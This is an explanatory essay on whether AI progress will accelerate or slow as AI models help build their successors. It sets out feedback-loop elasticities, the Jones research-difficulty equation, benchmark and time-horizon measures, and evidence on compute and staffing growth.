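# Will AI Progress Slow Down or Speed Up? Self-Improvement and the Evidence on Its Pace

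## What it means for AI progress to slow down or speed up

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the growth over time in what AI models can do. For most of the field's history, people alone produced this progress by thinking of better methods, writing programs and buying computers. AI models now do part of this work by writing code, running experiments and looking for cheaper ways to train their successors. A better model can therefore help produce the next one sooner, and so on. This loop could make progress faster and faster, keep its pace steady, or weaken as good ideas get harder to find. Telling these outcomes apart requires specifying how progress is measured, because the same progress can slow down in one unit and speed up in another.

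### Compute, algorithms and the loop between them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a company's chips carry out while training a model. Two companies can use the same amount of compute and produce models of very different quality, because one has a better method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a laboratory reproduces last year's result with a third of the compute, its algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The paper cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The training needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, shrank 700-fold by 2026,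 or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

Effective compute is the number of operations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a company uses four times as many operations as before, with methods three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. With the old methods, it would have needed twelve times as many operations as before to produce an equally good model. Multiplying the two assumes that better methods and more chips are interchangeable, which is only roughly true because some methods save a larger share of the compute in big training runs than in small ones.

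Higher algorithmic efficiency makes AI models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find further gains in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. There is also an older loop that doesn't require AI, in which past discoveries change how hard the next discovery is, usually making it harder.

To add up the loops, they use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one percent change in an input, with the other inputs constant. Write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ for the speed at which it improves and $C$ for capability. The condition for the loops to speed themselves up is

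$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. The product after it is the strength of the loop through AI. It multiplies how much capability responds to efficiency by how much the search for improvements responds to capability.

The threshold is one because the growth rate is the speed of improvement divided by efficiency, $\dot{A}/A$. Suppose that efficiency doubles. If the sum is 1.2, the speed of improvement rises 2.3-fold, so the growth rate rises by 15 percent. If the sum is 0.7, the speed of improvement rises only 1.6-fold, so the growth rate falls by 19 percent, even though efficiency gains more per month in absolute terms than it did before. If the sum is exactly one, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential.

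Above the threshold, AI's own contribution raises the growth rate even while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It may be only a temporary growth spurt, because elasticities can fall, for instance when AI has improved every part of the training process that it is good at improving and the remaining parts limit the pace.

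### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

All this is popularly called recursive self-improvement, a term that causes a lot of confusion because people define it differently. Cunningham and a co-author collected its uses in a note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Favaro and Clark reserve it for AI that improves itself with no people involved. Lambert uses it only when the feedback produces super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises.

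In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement is as old as toolmaking, since smiths have long used hammers to make better hammers. Stricter definitions require either that AI do all AI research or that growth accelerate, and either can happen without the other. AI could take over all AI research and still deliver slower and slower gains if the remaining ideas were hard enough to find. Growth could also accelerate while people still did part of the research. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion", treating runaway growth as a direct result of full automation. Cunningham and colleagues reply that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent runaway growth even after full automation.

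They therefore drop the term and use narrower ones. They call AI research automatable once AI can, without human help, make improvements at least as good as those human researchers make, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people after that point because of regulation or habit. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean capability going to infinity in finite time. This happens in the equations if the sum of elasticities stays above one forever, but no one should expect a physical system to follow the equations all the way.

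### Fast, faster, and faster because of AI

"AI progress is accelerating" can mean three things. The first is that progress is fast, which a single high growth rate can establish. The second is that progress is speeding up, which requires comparing two periods. The third and strongest is that progress is speeding up because of AI, which requires comparing actual progress with how the same laboratories would have done without their models' help, which nobody observes.

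AI progress can speed up without AI causing it, as 2024 shows. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that its index of model capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast that spring. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Few people credited AI research assistants, which were not yet very useful. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied this precedent to Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts that is still running. Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, and many observers credit the coding agents that its staff now use. nostalgebraist suspects that the cause of the 2024 speed-up took effect at Anthropic a year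 late, in which case Anthropic's speed-up is real but AI did not cause it.

Even a speed-up that AI causes may not sustain itself. If an AI assistant doubled every researcher's output but then stopped improving, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. For acceleration to continue, each new model has to add enough further help to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than expected, but as only moderate evidence for a loop that keeps accelerating on a fixed amount of compute.

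### Three yardsticks

Nobody can measure capability directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to extract it from benchmarks, which are standard tests with scored answers. A single benchmark soon loses its use, because the leading models all come to score near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one scale by exploiting their overlaps: where the same models have taken two tests, their scores reveal which test is harder. The method fits one curve to all the results together,

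$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ a slope for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now draws on 41. Release dates and training compute do not enter the calculation, so a straight trend over time is a finding and not an assumption.

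Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. The same gain in points raises scores by different amounts on different tests. Going from 145 to 150 lifts the expected score from 48 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but only from 49 to 59 percent on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so one model can't meaningfully be called ten percent more capable than another. Rates of progress can still be compared, because Epoch AI intends ten points to be an equally impressive gain anywhere on the scale. That equality depends partly on the method's assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also concede that no single number fully captures what a model can do, and chose one for simplicity.

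*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and a curve fitted to each model's results gives its chance of success at every length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes.

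METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon is measured in hours of human work, not the time the AI spends, which is usually much less. Near its horizon, a model may reliably complete some tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be quicker. METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the set of tasks it was using in mid-2026. That November it added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue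 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks. The model reads a text piece by piece and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, or token. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is why *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two as equivalent. Models can only be compared on a fixed text that none of them trained on. OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, uses a sample of its own code.

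According to the OpenAI figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on that sample and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, this drop of 0.08 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 8 percent more probability. A drop of 1 would multiply that probability by 2.7, but the loss cannot fall that far from 0.91 because it cannot go below zero. In practice the floor is higher than zero, since even a perfect predictor could not foresee every choice that a programmer makes.

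Loss also doesn't reflect any training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much this matters for models that anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, ECI still rose about half as fast as it did for the best downloadable models overall.

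### One series, two verdicts

Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts its time horizon fairly well through an exponential formula. Adding 0.55 to the score, on the scale of their paper, multiplies the horizon by 7.6, whether it started at a minute or a day. If the score rises at a steady rate, the horizon therefore grows exponentially. On the present ECI scale, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched.

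The table shows two invented series of time horizons over four years. The steady series doubles every six months. In the fading series, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

| Year | Steady: horizon (hours) | Hours gained | Doublings | Fading: horizon (hours) | Hours gained | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 2.0 | 12 | 8 | 1.6 |
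| 3 | 64 | 48 | 2.0 | 30 | 18 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 256 | 192 | 2.0 | 60 | 30 | 1.0 |

Both series curve upwards when plotted in hours, so either could look like an acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the steady series is a straight line and the fading series flattens. If each doubling adds five ECI points, the steady series gains ten points every year, while the fading series gains ten in the first year and five in the last.

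Which scale is better depends on the question. Measuring in hours is useful for estimating how much work a model could take over, but it implies that every doubling is a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. Few people would say that of two successive versions of a model. The logarithmic scale avoids this implication and is better suited to studying self-improvement, because the condition for self-sustaining acceleration concerns growth rates.

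From here on, "slowing" means that the growth rate falls, for quantities that can sensibly double, such as algorithmic efficiency, effective compute and the time horizon. On a scale such as ECI, where only differences have meaning, it means that the slope falls. "Speeding up" means that the rate or slope rises, and "steady" means that it stays the same. For pretraining loss, a steeper fall counts as speeding up. Progress can slow in this sense and still produce very large gains. The fading series slows in every year after the first but still goes from one hour to sixty.

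## The case for slowing: good improvements become rarer

AI companies improve their models largely by trial and error. Researchers, and increasingly AI agents, change a setting or a piece of code, train a small model, and keep the change if the result is better. Most changes don't help. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, or roughly 3 percent, according to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026).

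People who expect self-improvement to slow down think this rate will keep falling because the easiest changes are found first. They can accept that AI speeds up the search, but they think good changes become rarer faster than the search speeds up.

### Rarity against speed

Suppose an AI system tries $n$ changes a month and a share $p$ of possible changes are improvements. The average wait for an improvement is then $1/(np)$ months. With 100 tries a month and one good change in a hundred, the wait averages one month.

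Each improvement alters both numbers. It makes the next improvement $d$ times rarer, so $p$ falls to $p/d$. It also makes the system $k$ times faster at searching, so $n$ rises to $kn$. The next wait is therefore

$$\frac{1}{kn \cdot p/d} = \frac{d}{k} \cdot \frac{1}{np},$$

or $d/k$ times the last one. Take $d = 1.5$. If $k$ is 1.3, each wait is 15 percent longer than the one before. If $k$ is 1.8, each wait is 17 percent shorter.

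| Improvement | Wait in months, $k = 1.3$ | Total months | Wait in months, $k = 1.8$ | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5th | 1.8 | 6.8 | 0.48 | 3.6 |
| 10th | 3.6 | 20.7 | 0.19 | 5.0 |
| 20th | 15.2 | 107.2 | 0.03 | 5.8 |

In the slower case, by the time the system looks for its twentieth improvement, it searches 146 times as fast as it did at the start. Finding that improvement still takes 15 months, because good changes have become about 2,200 times rarer. So progress can slow even while AI keeps speeding up AI research enormously.

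In the faster case, the waits never add up to more than six times the first one. Taken literally, this means the system would make infinitely many improvements within six months. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses an older example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined computers taking over the research that doubles computing speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the faster computers need one year for the second, half a year for the third, and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after four years.

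No real process can do this, because designing, training and testing a new model always takes some minimum time. Once the waits reach that minimum, they stop shrinking. A ratio above one doesn't imply anything impossible, but it won't stay fixed either, because $d$ depends on which improvements remain and $k$ depends on what else holds up the work, such as a queue for chips.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the same comparison in a more general form. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback from better AI by the rate at which research gets harder, and small gains build on themselves only if the result exceeds one. In the example above, the result is $\ln k / \ln d$, which is 1.45 for the faster case and 0.65 for the slower one. Burtsev then multiplies this by the share of the feedback that survives human review, limited experiments and the work of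 building the next model. If only half survives, 1.45 drops to 0.73, and the waits grow even though the models are just as good at research.

One reply is that a better searcher may try better changes as well as more of them. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, compares a chess novice, who must calculate at length, with an expert, who understands the same position almost immediately. If each improvement makes the AI's tries 1.3 times as frequent and 1.2 times as likely to succeed, then $k$ is 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56, and each wait is 4 percent shorter than the last.

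The hit rate has to keep improving, though. A single 20 percent gain shortens every later wait for an improvement by a sixth, but each wait is still 15 percent longer than the last. Sunehag's own test for recursive self-improvement is whether each successor can make comparable further improvements with less work.

### The Jones equation

Economists usually describe growing difficulty with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the form that Cunningham and Shetty use, it is

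$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto R^{\gamma} A^{-\beta}.$$

The left side is the growth rate of the technology $A$, here algorithmic efficiency. $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\gamma$ is usually below one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The difficulty exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. Each time $A$ doubles, the growth rate from the same effort falls by a factor of $2^{\beta}$, so it halves if $\beta$ is one and drops to a quarter if $\beta$ is two.

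In the search example, if each improvement raises efficiency by 30 percent and makes the next one 1.5 times rarer, then the exponent $\beta$ satisfies $1.3^{\beta} = 1.5$, so $\beta$ is about 1.5.

With constant effort, any positive $\beta$ slows progress but never stops it. Efficiency eventually grows in proportion to $t^{1/\beta}$, where $t$ is time. This growth follows a straight line if $\beta$ is one and a square-root curve if $\beta$ is two.

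Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. $R$ then grows in proportion to $A$, so the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\gamma - \beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\gamma$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down if $\gamma$ is smaller.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, gives an example of a feedback loop that is far too weak to drive growth. A factory that spends 10 million dollars a year on production pays 5 million for research that makes it 3 percent more efficient. It can put the 300,000 dollars it saves each year into more research, but the first project takes over 16 years to pay for itself.

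The writer Ramez Naam made a starker argument, which the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes and disputes. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI that designed it. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty of this kind prevents runaway self-improvement.

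The essay answers that engineers can often avoid the hard version of a problem. For example, finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is intractable, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. Naam's calculation also assumes that each AI designs its successor from scratch, but a real AI could start from the existing model's code.

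### Chips, crops and medicine

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from other industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Its main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Maintaining that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

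The table gives results from one version of their calculation, which uses GDP per person to convert research spending into a number of researchers. Paired figures come from two ways of counting the relevant research.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Difficulty exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | −5.6% | 0.2 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.4% | 1.5 |
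| Corn | 1969–2009 | −5.0% or −8.7% | 3.7 or 6.3 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −2.2% or +2.4% | 1.6 or −1.8 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.4% | 2.6 |

For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compared the years of life saved with the number of scientific articles or clinical trials. According to the OECD, it again found that constant research effort brought smaller and smaller gains.

Research productivity fell almost everywhere, but the difficulty exponents differ enormously because they also depend on how much the technology improved. Research productivity in chips fell about as fast as in corn on the milder count, but chips improved far more in the meantime. At a doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times, so an 18-fold rise in researchers works out at only about 15 percent more researchers for each doubling. In corn, each doubling of yields would make research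 13 times harder, even with the lower exponent.

In the automated loop described above, with $\gamma$ close to one, an exponent like that of chips would let progress accelerate, while one like that of corn would make it fade. So general evidence that ideas get harder to find isn't enough to predict which will happen in AI. Researchers have only begun to estimate AI's own exponent.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the standard for research productivity. If a team of constant size adds the same number of bushels per acre every year, the percentage gain shrinks, and Bloom and colleagues count this as falling productivity. For many purposes percentage growth need not be the standard, but for self-improvement, growth rates are what matter.

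A more important limitation is that these industries mostly lack the loop that AI has. Better corn doesn't make plant breeders better at their work. We can therefore use the figures to learn about $d$, the growing rarity of improvements, but they reveal very little about $k$, the help that each improvement gives to the search. Sunehag adds that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, provided the work done per year grows quickly enough.

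### Low apples and high apples

The Jones equation sums up the state of a technology in one number. Cunningham and Shetty think that this misses something about AI agents, which are very good at finding some improvements and cannot find others at all. They compare AI research to picking apples. A person can reach every apple on the tree but picks slowly. An agent picks quickly and cheaply but only reaches the lowest part of the tree, which holds a share $\lambda$ of the apples. The share of apples left is

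$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1 - \lambda)e^{-r_H x_H},$$

where $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which they find apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick. The second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose the tree began with 100 apples, people have picked half of them at every height, and an agent can reach the lowest 60 percent of the tree. The agent picks 30 of the remaining 50 apples and then gets stuck. A second copy of the same agent finds nothing. A new model that reaches 80 percent picks 10 more, and one that reaches 90 percent picks another five. Each release brings a burst of progress, and then the pace returns to that of the human researchers.

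Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated in spring 2026 that an agent could improve well-optimised code by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. Running the agent twice would not double the gain.

Some of their evidence comes from a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2 as quickly as possible. Over 77 records, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. People invented Muon, a new method for adjusting the model's weights, which alone saved 21 percent. Two of the contributions made with AI saved about 1.2 percent by calling faster library code and about 0.9 percent by merging two operations on the chip. Karpathy's agent mostly adjusted existing settings, and some of its successful changes were just different random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start off a training run.

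Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who described AI as "knocking off the easiest of the problems" in mathematics. Agents have since solved much harder ones. Sunehag recounts that in September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents working for 88 hours proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, which was one of the most famous open problems in the field. The model is consistent with such advances, since each generation of agents may solve harder problems than the last. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much harder the problems are that each new generation can solve.

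To study this, Cunningham and Shetty let the next generation's reach depend on all the apples picked so far. Suppose each additional apple adds $b$ to the reach, and there are $f(\lambda)$ apples per unit of height just above the agents' present limit. A small increase in reach then leads to a further increase $b f(\lambda)$ times as large. Without human help, progress accelerates only if this product is greater than one. The agents' progress would therefore speed up where the apples are dense and slow down where they are sparse.

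The authors suspect that most improvements to pretraining are hard to find, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive. Prompts and the software around a model are easier to test, so more of the improvements to them are easy to find.

The apple-tree model is probably too pessimistic in two ways. It assumes a fixed set of improvements, but a real discovery often makes others possible. For example, one contestant borrowed a pattern of connections from computer vision, and later record-holders kept building on it. The model also leaves out the help that agents give to human researchers, who can then find the harder improvements faster.

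### The complexity brake and lossy self-improvement

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, proposed a broader reason for slowing, the "complexity brake". He argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen doubted that human-level AI would arrive by 2045, partly because science would have to accelerate massively to understand the brain in detail. This version of the argument is weaker now, because companies built today's models without that understanding, by training large networks on large amounts of data.

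In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, bases the case for slowing on engineering instead. Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to building AI, but thinks that each round of self-improvement loses some of the gain. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as the prediction error on a test text, but building a leading model means improving many things at once without making any of them worse. Lambert reckons that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance.

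A second loss comes from running many agents in parallel. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law from computer design, by which the part of a job that cannot be split up limits the speed-up. If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, even unlimited agents can make the whole job at most ten times faster. Lambert also expected that directing 10,000 agents at one problem would be nearly impossible.

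OpenAI did roughly that with the fluid equations a few months later. But a computer can check a mathematical proof, while researchers may have to run an expensive experiment to find out how much a change to a training method helps.

Checking also gets harder as good changes become rarer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that self-improvement may fizzle out because developers cannot expand their tests fast enough at the required quality. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes, of which 20 are good, and its test passes all the good ones but also 3 percent of the useless ones. About 20 useless changes get through, so half of what the agent keeps is worthless. If only seven of the 700 are good, three-quarters of what it keeps is worthless. A pass on the same test is then less reliable, and the agent has to spend more compute on each candidate.

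Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, but doesn't specify a unit. Linear progress would be a slowdown if measured by algorithmic efficiency, but a steady pace if measured by ECI. The losses Lambert describes are good reasons to expect a smaller $k$ than enthusiasts do, but they don't show that $k$ is smaller than $d$. The losses may also shrink. A reader of the essay replied that better models will write better training data, which could offset the growing complexity.

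### Ceilings and growth spurts

Some parts of the process have a limit, even if improvements stay easy to find. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels use 50 percent of a chip's theoretical speed, their efficiency can at most double. Other parts have no apparent limit. For example, the contest to train a GPT-2-level model has already produced a 32-fold speed-up.

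A part without a limit can still run into the limits of the others. Suppose that training requires two processes whose compute costs add up. Overall efficiency $A$ then follows

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}.$$

If both processes start with an efficiency of 2, each uses half of the compute and the overall efficiency is 1. Making the second process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency to 1.82, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited progress on the second process can only double overall efficiency, because the first still uses as much compute as before.

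The elasticity falls as the second process improves. At the start, a one percent gain in that process adds 0.5 percent to overall efficiency. After the tenfold improvement, another one percent gain adds only 0.09 percent.

If AI can improve only the second process, progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, even though AI is still getting better at its part of the work. Progress picks up again if AI learns to improve the first process too. So a few quarters of acceleration, even when AI clearly caused it, are weak evidence about the following years. Ord argues more generally that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because later returns may differ.

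Slow improvement loops can also limit the speed of AI progress. Ord notes that a loop takes seconds for redesigning the software around a model, months for better pretraining, and decades for new kinds of chip-making machines. The short loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so their gains soon run out unless the longer loops also make progress.

Ord finds it plausible that growth would first accelerate and then settle into a new exponential, at a pace set by the shortest achievable self-improvement loop. Capability would level off only later. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that the possibility is still credible.

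Limits like these apply to a particular method, and a new method can remove them. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder without bound as capability approaches the current method's limit, so any acceleration within that method eventually ends. A scientific advance can raise the limit. Progress then follows a series of S-curves, each starting slowly, rising steeply and flattening.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicted that language models would level off well below superhuman ability unless developers added capabilities such as memory and iterative exploration. Reasoning models and coding agents have since added much of the iterative exploration, and progress has continued.

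Finding a new method is also a search, however, and probably succeeds much less often than adjusting settings. Lambert expects AI to make the industry far better at small, measurable improvements, but doubts that these will lead to the next big change of method. If Lambert is right, starting each new curve still depends on human researchers. But $d$ may drop again just as the old improvements run out if AI can also find new methods.

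## The case for steady progress: growing compute and research effort

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of leading AI models doubled roughly every seven months. Researchers had presumably used up many of the easiest improvements by the end of that period, yet the doublings didn't take longer. People who expect progress to stay steady think this is because AI companies kept buying more chips and hiring more researchers, which made up for the growing difficulty. If so, progress will continue at the same pace in the near term as long as this effort keeps growing as fast as before.

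### How growing effort cancels growing difficulty

In the Jones equation, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort and falls as efficiency improves. Write $g_A$ for the growth rate of efficiency and $g_R$ for that of effort. Taking logarithms of the equation and differentiating over time gives

$$\frac{1}{g_A}\frac{dg_A}{dt} = \gamma g_R - \beta g_A.$$

The left side is the percentage change in the growth rate itself. On the right, growing effort pushes the rate up and growing difficulty pulls it down. When the two are equal, efficiency grows at a constant rate. Economists call this a balanced growth path. Setting the right side to zero gives

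$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ is the return to research. On a balanced growth path, we can calculate it without knowing either exponent by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. If both triple every year, the return is one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return of about one from rough figures, but warn that this method works only while efficiency grows at a nearly constant rate. A return above one means $\gamma > \beta$, which is the condition for fully automated research to speed up on a fixed stock of chips.

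Growth also returns to the balanced path after a disturbance, which helps to explain why the trends look so regular. Suppose that both exponents are one, that effort and efficiency triple every year, and that a new tool suddenly doubles everyone's output. The growth rate of efficiency jumps from 1.10 to 2.20. But faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the rate falls to 1.32 after a year and 1.16 after two. Efficiency ends up twice as high as it would have been, which puts the laboratory about seven and a half months ahead of its old schedule. Progress then continues at the old pace, because a lasting speed-up requires effort to keep growing faster than before.

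### Constant effort and constantly growing effort

If a laboratory always employs 1,000 researchers, its research effort stays constant and its progress slows down. Adding 1,000 researchers every year doesn't prevent this, because the first addition doubles the staff and the tenth increases it by only 10 percent. For progress to stay steady, research effort has to grow by the same percentage each year.

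Suppose that efficiency is tripling every year, a continuous growth rate of $g_0 = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, when the laboratory freezes its effort. With $g_R$ at zero, only the drag from difficulty remains, so $dg_A/dt = -\beta g_A^2$. It follows that $1/g_A$ rises by $\beta$ every year, and

$$g_A(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 + \beta g_0 t}.$$

The table compares two values of the difficulty exponent with a laboratory whose effort grows fast enough to stay on the balanced path. Efficiency starts at 1 in each case.

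| Years after the freeze | Growing effort: rate | Efficiency | Frozen, $\beta = 0.3$: rate | Efficiency | Frozen, $\beta = 1$: rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 3 | 0.83 | 2.6 | 0.52 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 9 | 0.66 | 5.4 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 243 | 0.41 | 26 | 0.17 | 6.5 |

The growth rate halves in 11 months if the exponent is one and in three years if it is 0.3. The exponent also determines how much effort must grow to keep progress steady. If $\gamma$ is one, for efficiency to keep tripling every year, effort must also triple every year with an exponent of one, but grow only 39 percent a year with an exponent of 0.3.

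### How fast the inputs are growing

Research effort combines people, computing power for experiments and AI labour, which grow at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues average these growth rates, weighting each input by its share of research spending. They reason that a company would move money between inputs until an extra dollar bought the same progress from each. Under that condition, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input.

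Chips are the best-documented input. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip drove a surge. Additions may have slowed further since, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too.

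According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the chips' capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, so the supply of AI labour can grow quickly even when growth in raw computing power is slowing.

The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although companies have disclosed little about models released after 2024. Final training runs use a small part of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs used about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90 percent.

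Staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Spending on compute has grown faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Higher prices may explain part of such increases, so spending must be adjusted for them before it can be used as a measure of effort.

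These figures roughly account for the historical pace. If a third of research spending goes to staff, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and two-thirds to compute, which grows 3.3-fold, research effort triples every year. With a return of one, algorithmic efficiency also triples, which matches the usual estimate for pretraining. If growth in compute drops to 2.5-fold, effort and efficiency eventually grow 2.5-fold as well. Current chip trends alone would therefore suggest a mild slowdown.

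AI labour could offset it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that research effort is now growing much faster than their own calculation assumes. They can't calculate how much faster, because no laboratory publishes what share of its research budget it spends on AI labour. If AI labour started from a tiny base, it may still be a small part of total research effort even after growing 100-fold.

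### What could end the growth of inputs

No input can triple every year for long. A laboratory with 5,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have 3.6 million after six years. Companies would run out of suitable researchers well before that, so continued growth in research labour has to come from AI.

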